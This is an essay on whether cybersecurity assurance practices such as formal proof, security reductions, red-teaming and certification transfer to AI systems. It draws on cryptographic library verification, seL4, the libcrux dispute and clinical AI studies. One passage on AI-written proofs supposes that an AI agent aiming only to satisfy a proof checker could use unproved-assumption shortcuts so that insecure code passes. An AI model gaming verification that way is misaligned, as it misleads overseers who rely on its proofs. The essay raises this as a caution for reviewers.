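# Whether Cybersecurity Norms Can Transfer to AI Assurance

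## What is assurance, and which cybersecurity norms could AI borrow?

Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify a claim that a system will never, or only very rarely, fail in a given way. According to the UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), it grew out of accounting, and other fields, including cybersecurity, later adapted it. Cybersecurity, the protection of computers and data from people who would misuse them, now has established ways of earning trust in a product. Regulators, engineers and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed using them for AI. They may not provide the same assurance there, because most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and nobody writes that behaviour down.

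An encryption library and a diagnostic model show how much the resulting claims can differ. SymCrypt is the encryption library that Microsoft builds into Windows and its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* presents computer-checked proofs for two of its algorithms: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to recover, and SHA-3, which condenses data into a short fingerprint. Preview builds of Windows already run the proved code. The proofs establish that the code gives the result the public standard prescribes for every input that meets stated conditions. For example, one step of ML-KEM transforms a list of 256 whole numbers, each smaller than 3,329. The theorem covers all of the more than 10^900 possible lists, which are far too many to test one by one.

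The claim has limits, and the buyer can find out what they are. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) extended the proofs to 16,700 lines of code, some of it experimental. They state what a user must still trust, such as the compiler, and what they did not prove, chiefly that the code leaks no secrets through its timing.

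In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three products that detect bleeding in the brain on the same 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. All three had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European CE mark. The products caught 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3% of the 176 scans that showed bleeding. The on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had caught 86.4%. A hospital choosing between the products could not have learned of these differences from the clearances. The results also come from one hospital's patients and one manufacturer's scanners, so they may not hold elsewhere. Järlevi and colleagues advise hospitals to test such software locally before they use it.

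### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states precisely what a system or component must do, so that someone can check whether it does it. The specification for the ML-KEM step above is fourteen lines of pseudocode in a US federal standard. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the requirements and the specification capture what people need.

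Engineers can verify a system well and still fail to validate it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that faulty verification has caused no modern aircraft accident, although the industry relies mainly on code review, analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures to validation. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, a hazard the designers had not dealt with.

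Medical researchers use "validation" differently, for almost any test of a model on new patients. Most of these tests measure how often a product agrees with an expert, not whether patients fare better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. It found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three had measured outcomes such as death or readmission. The FDA has monitoring channels that outsiders cannot see, so a missing trial does not prove lax oversight. But an earlier count, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 218 of 903 submissions explicitly stated that no clinical performance study had taken place.

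Testing a system also requires a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the system passed. It can be a rule, a reference answer, a person or another model. The SymCrypt team checked its formal version of each standard against official test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs. In Stockholm the oracle was a radiologist, who called in a neuroradiologist for doubtful cases. They examined only the 385 scans that at least one of the three programs or two radiologist readers had flagged, so if all five missed a bleed, their answers would have counted as correct.

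### Safety and security

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Cryptographers usually assume the attacker has the algorithm, the network traffic and a great deal of computing power, and lacks only the secret key. The Stockholm study needed no threat model, because nobody in it was trying to fool the software.

That is roughly the line between security and safety. In the engineering of critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby use "safety" for harm that a system may do to its surroundings and "security" for harm that the surroundings may do to the system. A missed bleed is a safety failure. If someone forges a scan so that the software misses a bleed, a security failure has caused a safety failure. They cite a British slogan to this effect, "if it's not secure it's not safe". AI writers use "safety" for many more harms, which may include biased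 decisions, a chatbot's help to someone building a weapon, and the loss of human control over very capable systems.

The distinction changes what counts as good evidence. Safety engineers can often treat dangerous events as accidents that happen at some rate, which they can estimate from a sample. Attacks do not happen at random. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, ordinary users may never encounter it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Cybersecurity norms developed in response to such attackers, so they focus on the worst input. A hospital, however, worries mostly about typical patients, so good average performance may be very valuable to it.

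### Behaviour learned from examples

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Developers start with arbitrary weights. They feed in an example, such as a head scan, compare the output with the right answer, and express the error as a single number. They then use calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The training program shifts every weight a little in that direction and repeats the process with further examples, many thousands of times. For the three products in Stockholm, the right answers came from radiologists who had labelled old scans. Developers never write a rule for what bleeding looks like. The finished weights hold whatever regularities happened to reduce the error, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads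 code.

The mistakes are just as hard to explain. One of the Stockholm products made 110 false marks, 85 of them on normal structures along the brain's midline (the falx and the neighbouring sinus). Another product made 17 false marks for which the reviewing experts could find no cause in the image. In ordinary software, an engineer would look for the line of code that caused such errors.

Verification normally requires understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They also see a problem with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build into their products. The developer of such a model cannot list the hazards or write the safety requirements because it does not know where customers will use the model.

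### Proof, statistics and judgment

Assurance draws on proof, statistics and judgment, usually in combination. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions and no others. Statistics give a rate, with a margin of error, for cases that come from the same source as the sample. Judgment is the considered opinion of people with relevant experience. SymCrypt's assurance relies mainly on a theorem, but people still had to judge that the formal text matches the standard. The claim for the best of the bleed detectors is statistical. It found 159 of 176 bleeds, which puts its true detection rate for such patients between 85.0% and 94.3% at 95% confidence. That figure also depends on the judgment of the doctors who decided which scans showed bleeding.

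Performance rates measured in one setting often don't hold in another. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and estimated that the detection rate fell by 7–8% between benchmark scans and clinical use. The problem was worse for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sells a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the program's second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. This version uses decision trees rather than a neural network, but it also learns from data. To catch 60% of cases, one health system would have needed to set the alarm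 at a score of 14 and another at 37, even though each had tuned the program to its own past patients.

Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies and found a score of 0.65.

For critical systems, engineers want to know how often the system fails and how confident they can be in that estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure probability below 10^-9 per hour, held with 95% confidence, meaning that the assessors expect to be wrong one time in twenty. The failure probability comes from reliability analysis, and the confidence level comes from expert judgment.

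Failed attacks are hard to interpret as evidence of robustness. In *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a lecture on guarantees in machine learning, Szyller (2026) orders guarantees from empirical ("we tested it") through statistical to formal, and places most of what AI developers offer for robustness at the empirical end. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but Szyller objects that an unsuccessful one puts no bound on what a better attacker could do. The weight given to a failed attack therefore depends on a judgment about the people who tried.

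### Five norms and the test of transfer

Five practices carry much of the trust that people place in secure software:

1. Prove against a specification. Engineers state exactly what the code must do, and a computer checks a proof that it does so.
2. Rest security on a hard problem. Cryptographers show that anyone who broke their scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that has defeated every expert so far.
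3. Attack before the enemy does. The owner of a system invites skilled people, often called a red team, to break into it and explain how they did it.
4. Report and patch flaws. Finders tell the vendor, the vendor repairs the product, and a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each flaw a standard name.
5. Certify independently at graded levels. Examiners outside the company inspect the product, and the certificate states how deep they went, as under the international Common Criteria scheme.

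The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, makes the most direct official case for borrowing. Its *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability, collects proposals from public comments. Anthropic and Microsoft suggested red-team exercises, Google DeepMind suggested rewards for people who find flaws, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance proposed a catalogue modelled on CVE. NTIA considered all these proposals sound and liked the rewards best. It also wanted the law to require some accountability measures in proportion to risk. Some commenters argued that security and privacy regimes should not be a model for AI, and NTIA conceded that AI would also need new approaches. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws a closer link, describing AI red-teaming as a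 specialised evolution of cybersecurity red-teaming.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that red-teaming and random tests give "very low confidence" in a system that nobody understands in detail. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on who does the attacking, and that the choice of threats is loose enough for the exercise to become theatre. Others wonder how much AI can borrow from security. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker observes that people are still working on how to protect one user's data from another, sixty years after shared computers raised the problem. Schneier (2026) takes a middle position in *On AI Security*, predicting that the measurement methods of software security will "probably" work for AI but will not directly measure how secure a system is.

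A norm transfers fully if the same practice, carried out with the same care, supports as strong a claim about an AI system as it does about ordinary software. It may also support a weaker claim, or none. The practice should be judged against what it achieves in security today, where certified products still have vulnerabilities. The result can differ between claims about the same product, and supporters and doubters of transfer are often talking about different claims.

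If engineers prove that the code multiplying a network's weights does its arithmetic correctly, their proof can be as strong as SymCrypt's, because multiplication is just as clearly specified. The proof doesn't show whether the network can detect bleeding, because nobody has a specification of bleeding to prove the network against. In red-teaming, an attack that fools the network demonstrates a flaw as surely as a break-in does on a server. A month of failed attacks supports only a modest claim about security in either field. Whether that claim is even weaker for AI depends on how much of the range of possible attacks the testers could try.

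## What does a proof or a cryptographic guarantee establish?

Proving that code matches its specification protects against different failures than basing security on a hard mathematical problem does. ML-KEM, the key-agreement method whose code Microsoft's engineers verified, needs both protections. It could fail because of a coding error or, even if the code matches the published standard exactly, because the mathematics behind the standard turns out to be weak.

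### How a proof about software works

The best-known verified program of nontrivial size is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single bug can do almost any damage. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, kept theirs very small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They finished the main proof in 2009 and described it in the paper *seL4*.

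The team wrote two specifications. The upper one describes what each operation does, but not how it does it. For instance, it allows the kernel to run any ready program next. The lower one specifies the method. The kernel chooses programs by priority, and programs of equal priority take turns. The C code adds the queues and pointers that make this fast.

To connect the layers, the team then had to show that for every step the C code could take, the lower specification allows a matching step, and that code and specification still correspond afterwards. If they correspond at the start and every step preserves the match, they correspond after any number of steps, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs. A second proof of the same kind links the lower specification to the upper one. In both proofs, the team assumed that user programs could do anything to the memory they can reach, so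 the theorem covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones.

Testing establishes much less than a proof, even when it looks thorough. The team gives the example of code that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Testing it on 4 and 2, then on 8 and 16, runs every line and takes both branches. The code still fails on 0 and −1, because it divides by zero. Anyone trying to prove the code safe would have to show that the divisor is never zero, and would be unable to.

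People wrote the 200,000-line seL4 proof, and a program called Isabelle checked it. The part of Isabelle that does the checking is small, and the seL4 team estimated that a skeptic could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. A reader therefore does not have to understand the proof or trust the people who wrote it.

The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two and a half to design, specify and program the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. Verifying the C code uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing and other checks had found 16. Linking the two specifications led to some 500 changes in them, about half of which concerned mistakes in the design or its algorithms.

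### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel all worked correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program on some types of processor, so users of those processors no longer need to trust the compiler. They must still trust the start-up code and, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly. They must also trust that the hardware works as its makers describe, that nobody has tampered with it, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory.

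The seL4 project has also proved that the kernel keeps information confidential, but only for the channels in its hardware model. That model leaves out timing, so the proof does not rule out a program learning secrets from how long an operation takes. The original team wrote that their proof did not make seL4 secure for all purposes, because "secure" would first have to be defined for each application.

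Independent testing provides some evidence that proofs of this sort hold up in practice. CompCert is a compiler that French researchers verified. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes how another group generated random C programs, ran them through several compilers and looked for disagreements. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers and a handful in CompCert, all in a front end that nobody had verified at the time. As of 2025, nobody had found a bug in the verified parts.

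### Security reductions

A program can follow its specification and still leak secrets if the specified scheme is weak. For public-key schemes, cryptographers give a conditional proof of security called a security reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. They cannot prove outright that such a scheme is unbreakable, because that proof would also settle P versus NP, an open question in computer science.

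A scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 has one of the simplest reductions. The owner picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Finding the secret primes from n is the factoring problem. The reduction shows that anyone who can recover the encrypted number can factor n:

1. Suppose somebody has an attacking program. Given a remainder, it returns a number whose square leaves that remainder.
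2. Choose a number at random, square it, and give the program only the remainder. With n = 77 and a choice of 10, the square is 100 and the remainder is 23.
3. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Nothing about the 23 reveals which of them produced it, so the program's answer cannot depend on the choice.
4. If the program returns 32, subtract 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. An answer of 45 exposes 7 in the same way. The answers 10 and 67 are useless, so half the time one has to start again with a new number.

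After twenty rounds, the chance of still having no factor is below one in a million. Anyone with the attacking program could therefore factor by adding a little arithmetic, so if factoring is infeasible, no such program exists.

The theorem covers only one kind of attack. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choosing can follow the same steps, using the owner in place of the program, and factor n. Modern reductions therefore start from an explicit threat model, which usually lets the attacker obtain such decryptions. The reduction for ML-KEM starts from such a model and ends at a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In effect, the attacker must solve a large system of equations with small random errors added.

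RSA, the most famous public-key scheme, has a weaker foundation than Rabin's. Factoring breaks it, but nobody has proved that breaking it requires factoring.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure how hard an attack is in bits of security. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n steps. For a well-designed cipher with a 128-bit key, the best known attack takes about as much work as trying all 2^128 keys (about 3.4 × 10^38). A billion machines that each tried a trillion keys a second would need 10.8 billion years to try them all, and on average would find the right one in half that time. Each bit removed from the key halves the work, so the same machines could try every 74-bit key in 19 seconds.

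Public keys have to be longer because factoring methods are much faster than trying every possible divisor. The blog post *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit RSA key at about 74 bits of security, and US standards rate a 2,048-bit RSA key at 112 bits.

People test these estimates in public by trying to factor a list of challenge numbers that the company behind RSA once published. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number on 3 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, then factored an 896-bit number with the help of its model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 years of work for a single graphics processor. Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on such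 processors and used no new mathematics, so the record fits the old estimates rather well. It shows that work on this scale has become cheap and easy to organise. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a 2,048-bit key was still out of reach for conventional computers that September.

### When the hard problem turns out to be easy

SIKE's failure was much worse. It was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist even quantum computers. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding certain maps between elliptic curves, and its basic design had been public since 2011. In July 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept SIKE in its competition for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in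 about an hour on one processor core.

The designers had meant that version of SIKE to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, but the attack took an hour on one core, or roughly 2^43 elementary steps. The reduction was still correct, because breaking SIKE did mean solving the underlying problem, which turned out to be easy. Users had to publish extra points on their curves, and an attacker could use those points and a theorem from 1997 to work out the secret map. Eleven years without a successful attack had been weaker evidence of security than it looked, perhaps because few people had tried that branch of mathematics on the scheme.

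In November 2026, a new result challenged the assumption that ML-KEM's security rests on. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-KEM uses. A group of cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They estimated that it would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, even against the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks still require much less computation, so the practical security level has not changed. The group is worried about the trend, because if designers enlarged the scheme in a certain way, its security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. It also expects the attack to improve. It still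 recommends moving to the new standards, along with combining schemes that depend on different mathematics and building systems so that owners can replace a scheme quickly.

A few days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods. Matthew Prince, who heads the network company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised assuming that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

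Bits of security measure how many steps the best known attack takes, but a few companies and governments currently know of attacks that others do not. An outsider can still compute the published figure for an RSA key but cannot tell how out of date it is.

### The libcrux dispute

Almost every verified product has a verification boundary, the line between code that a formal proof covers and code that users trust without one. In 2026, two groups of specialists argued publicly about where that line was in libcrux, a Cryspen product that the company describes as "a formally verified cryptographic library".

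In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two computers. On machines without a certain built-in instruction, the library used an unverified substitute that corrupted SHA-3 hashes. Cryspen fixed the bug, but it published no warning, according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), and an outsider eventually filed one.

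*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), by Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code. One of these had made real decryptions fail in the messaging app Signal. Another came from a message counter that reset to zero without warning after reaching about 4.3 billion. The affected encryption methods require a different number for every message under the same key, and a repeat can let an attacker read or forge messages. In a third case, a verified routine correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it ignored the error and crashed because the correct line had been commented out.

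Cryspen's chief scientist, Bhargavan, responded a week after the first findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argues that a proof covers only the verified modules, and that users must still trust the compiler, the proof tools and the code around the verified core. He acknowledged two of the bugs, one of them his own, and noted that libcrux was an early release with parts still unverified. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he wrote. He also promised clearer documentation and security warning policy.

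Bhargavan's wider experience supports part of this. HACL*, an older library he helped build, has been in use since 2017, including in Firefox. Most of its bugs have been found in small pieces of unverified connecting code, though its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Verification has also caught flaws that other methods missed. In the slides for his talk *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, he credits it with exposing KyberSlash, a timing leak that several other libraries shared.

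Kobeissi took the sentence about verified code as an invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors on the verified side of the line. (CE Labs is a company that Cryspen spun off in June 2026 to do its cryptographic engineering, and Kobeissi's texts now use that name.)

The first error was in rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers into fewer bits and later expands them. Expansion ends with a division by a power of two, and rounding correctly requires adding half the divisor first. Cryspen's specification always added 1,664, which is the right amount for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. As a result, a zero compressed to one bit expanded to 832 under Cryspen's specification, instead of zero as the federal standard requires. The second error left out a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. In both cases the specification was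 wrong but the running code was right. The third error was a false statement, inside a proof, that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit.

A proof checker should have rejected these proofs immediately, because correct code cannot match a wrong specification. But the build system accepted them without checking them. Some were slow to check, so the default settings skipped them, and Kobeissi found no automated job that ever enabled those checks. Cryspen's status table still listed the modules as fully verified.

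Bhargavan and Kobeissi mean different things by "verified code". Bhargavan means running code that a machine-checked proof ties to a specification, so a bug in verified code would be a wrong result despite the proof. None of Kobeissi's three examples is such a bug. Kobeissi uses the term for everything a buyer would rely on because of the label, including the specification and every proof listed as complete in the documentation. Bhargavan's usage is standard among specialists, and his statement about running code holds under that definition. But it holds partly because nobody had checked the proofs in question, so those modules were not verified by his own definition, and a buyer who read the status table would have been misled.

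Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account, accused it of bad faith and then adopted the fixes under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan's reply asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient, but does not otherwise address these claims. More usefully, Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon handled them better because it documented what each proof covers and reran the proofs automatically whenever the code changed.

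### Proofs written by AI

AI is greatly reducing the human labour that careful upkeep of this kind takes. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A month later Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that agents directed by its staff took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. It doesn't matter that AI wrote these proofs, because a small checker inspects every step.

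Software verification should benefit from AI agents too. In the first stage of the seL4 kernel's proof, 80% of the effort went into the long, repetitive work of proving invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation has to preserve. One later change to less than 5% of the code required about a person-year of new proof. If AI agents can redo such proofs in days, developers will have less reason to skip the ones that are slow to do by hand.

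They will still have to decide what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2, which is short enough for anyone to compare with the formal version. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to compare because it depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and a mistake in one definition would yield a valid proof of a different theorem. Software specifications are more like the classification, and Cryspen's misplaced 1,664 was this kind of mistake. The National Academies hope for AI tools that turn written requirements into formal specifications, but someone would then have to judge whether those specifications capture what people wanted. Official test inputs, like those the SymCrypt team used, help with that and would probably have revealed that zero expanded to 832.

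Automation also creates a new way for verification to fail. Cryspen's proof tool, hax, translates code into a language in which engineers can reason about it. In a second paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five insecure programs that passed their tests and that hax translated without a warning. Some used shortcuts that let an engineer assume statements without proving them. An AI agent whose only goal is to make the checker accept a proof could use the same shortcuts, so a reviewer needs to read the list of assumptions even when nobody reads the proof.

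### Assumptions that anyone can attack

That list of assumptions is the most unusual thing security offers. Users of seL4 can read a page of assumptions and decide which ones worry them. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE using only its public description. Kobeissi worked from a public copy of the code and used a single zero to show that a specification was wrong. Weis published the two prime factors of his 896-bit number on his website, where anyone can multiply them and quickly confirm the factorization. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding are an uncomfortable exception, because the public has to trust the companies about how serious they are.

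These assumptions could still be false, but because they were open to attack, people could tell which one had failed and which products depended on it. Without a specification of bleeding, the makers of the Stockholm bleed detectors could not have published a similar list of assumptions for their networks' judgments.

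## What would it mean for an AI system to be correct?

A sorting routine, which puts a list of numbers in order, is correct if no number in its output is smaller than the one before it and the output contains exactly the numbers that were in the input. Without the second condition, a routine that always returned an empty list would count as correct. Anyone can check both conditions for any list without knowing how the routine works, and engineers can prove that a particular routine always meets them.

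Nobody can write down similar conditions for "recognise a pedestrian", though it sounds just as clear. A camera delivers brightness values for millions of pixels, and no one can state which combinations amount to a pedestrian. People would also disagree about some cases, such as a child in a pram or someone reflected in a shop window. "Give sound medical advice" is even harder to specify, because the right answer to the same typed question differs between patients, and competent doctors often disagree about it.

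Engineers do write requirements for such tasks. In an example from *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, under a listed set of conditions. A tester can tell from this which scenes to try, but whoever labels the scenes must still decide what counts as "pedestrian", "near" and "correct". According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the vision networks Yolo and LaneNet come with no stated limit on how large their errors can be.

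### The world and the machine

In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the software engineer Michael Jackson explains why some tasks have specifications and others do not. He separates the machine that programmers build from the part of the world it is meant to affect. A requirement describes the world, while a specification describes only the signals that pass between the world and the machine. To connect the two, engineers also need true statements about how the world behaves. Jackson writes the relationship as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement R follows logically from the environment statements E and the specification S.

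Jackson's main example is a lift that must stop at the requested floor. The control program can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification can be "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on", and the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. The programmer needs to know nothing else about lifts. If the brakes wear and the car starts to coast for 12 inches, passengers will face a step even though the program still meets its specification.

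A pedestrian detector receives pixel values. To derive its specification, we would need a statement like the one about the lift sensor, saying what the pixel values must be when someone is standing in the road. Nobody knows how to write that statement. "Report a pedestrian whenever one is present" is about people in the road, so by Jackson's definition it is a requirement, not a specification. A medical chatbot has the same problem. It receives only text, but the requirement concerns the patient's health, which also depends on symptoms the patient forgot to mention and on whether the patient follows the advice.

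Other parts of the same product may have good specifications. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes an automatic braking system in which a learned detector passes its results to a controller with fixed rules. The controller must brake when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. Engineers could prove that it does, but their proof would cover only the pedestrians the detector reports.

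Even where a specification is possible, people can derive the wrong one. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Mary Shaw, 2026) gives a simplified account of a chemical reactor accident that Nancy Leveson described in 1986. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the term meant the settings under the program's control, such as valve positions. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, the program left the settings alone and the reactor overheated.

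Brazendale and Lloyd give more detail in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*. The fault was a low oil level in a gearbox, and the program responded by holding the cooling water at a low flow. The operators were busy with the oil alarm and did not notice the heat until the reactor discharged its contents into the air. The programmers had taken "controlled variables" to include the water flow, but keeping the temperature steady would have required increasing that flow. A formal proof that the program was correct under the programmers' reading would have succeeded. The plant had carried out a hazard study, but the people involved did not understand what went on inside a computer.

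### From correctness to fitness for purpose

Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that engineers should stop treating correctness as the goal and instead seek confidence that a system is fit for its purpose. Correctness means that code matches its specification, but specifications omit much of what people need. Clients leave out what seems obvious to them, and designers keep the reasons for their decisions in their heads. At one chemical plant Shaw visited, experienced operators used to notice trouble from a new smell or a change in sound as they walked around. Those warnings were lost when the company moved monitoring to a central control room.

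Checking only code also misses errors in data. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company first explained, in Shaw's summary, that it had validated its code months earlier and had only released new data. Neural networks are an extreme case, since nearly all their behaviour comes from their weights, which are data.

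Shaw would have designers decide how much confidence each important property needs, rather than lower standards across the board. They would demand more where failure does more harm or where nobody is likely to notice a problem in time. This is sensible, but "fit for purpose" is vague enough that a vendor could use it to excuse almost anything. Shaw guards against that with a written record called a credential. Each entry gives an attribute, its value, how credible that value is and where it came from.

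Shaw's own example is about a program's response time. The credential below is for the best of the three bleed detectors that Järlevi and colleagues tested in Stockholm. Its measured values are real, but the requirement, proof and credibility ratings are illustrative.

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | at least 86.4% | 95% confidence needed | requirement: match the on-call radiologist |
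| Detection rate | 90.3% (85.0–94.3%) | high for this hospital, low for others | test on 3,902 emergency scans |
| Loss of detection rate between benchmark and clinic | 7–8% | medium | review of 45 studies of similar software |
| Arithmetic in the code | correct for every input | high | formal proof |
| Resistance to forged scans | unknown | none | no test |

The detector's score of 90.3% seems to meet the hospital's requirement, but the margin of error extends below 86.4%, so the hospital cannot be as confident as it wanted to be. According to the last row, nobody has looked at forged scans. A clearance marked only "approved" would omit both facts.

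Credentials list proofs, tests and judgments together but do not make them comparable. "High" means something different for a theorem about every input than for a test at one hospital. Shaw suggests using techniques from systematic reviews to combine such evidence, but leaves open how to choose the best set of assurance methods for a project. A credential also covers only the properties that somebody thought to include.

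### Eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Engineers of critical systems have a more systematic way of deciding which properties matter. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it into eight steps, most of which they illustrate with aircraft:

1. Describe the environment. For an autopilot, this includes the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail.
2. Write the system requirements, which state what effect the system should have. An autopilot might have to hold altitude within a certain range.
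3. Analyse the hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody commanded it.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates. In civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Validate the requirements by showing that they deal with every hazard. A remedy can create new hazards, as when a fire-suppression system itself fails, so engineers repeat these steps until nothing changes.
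6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build the system and verify that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Make the assurance case, a structured argument that all of this is enough to justify putting the system into service.

Most of the process comes before anyone writes code, and so do the failures that Bloomfield and Rushby blame for modern aircraft accidents. These failures occur in step 5, not step 7, and often stem from mistakes in the first four steps. They give no count of accidents to support this, but investigators have documented their main example, the Boeing 737 MAX, in great detail.

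### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that Boeing had not rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as dangerous enough to require a second sensor in its hazard assessment. But it also cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

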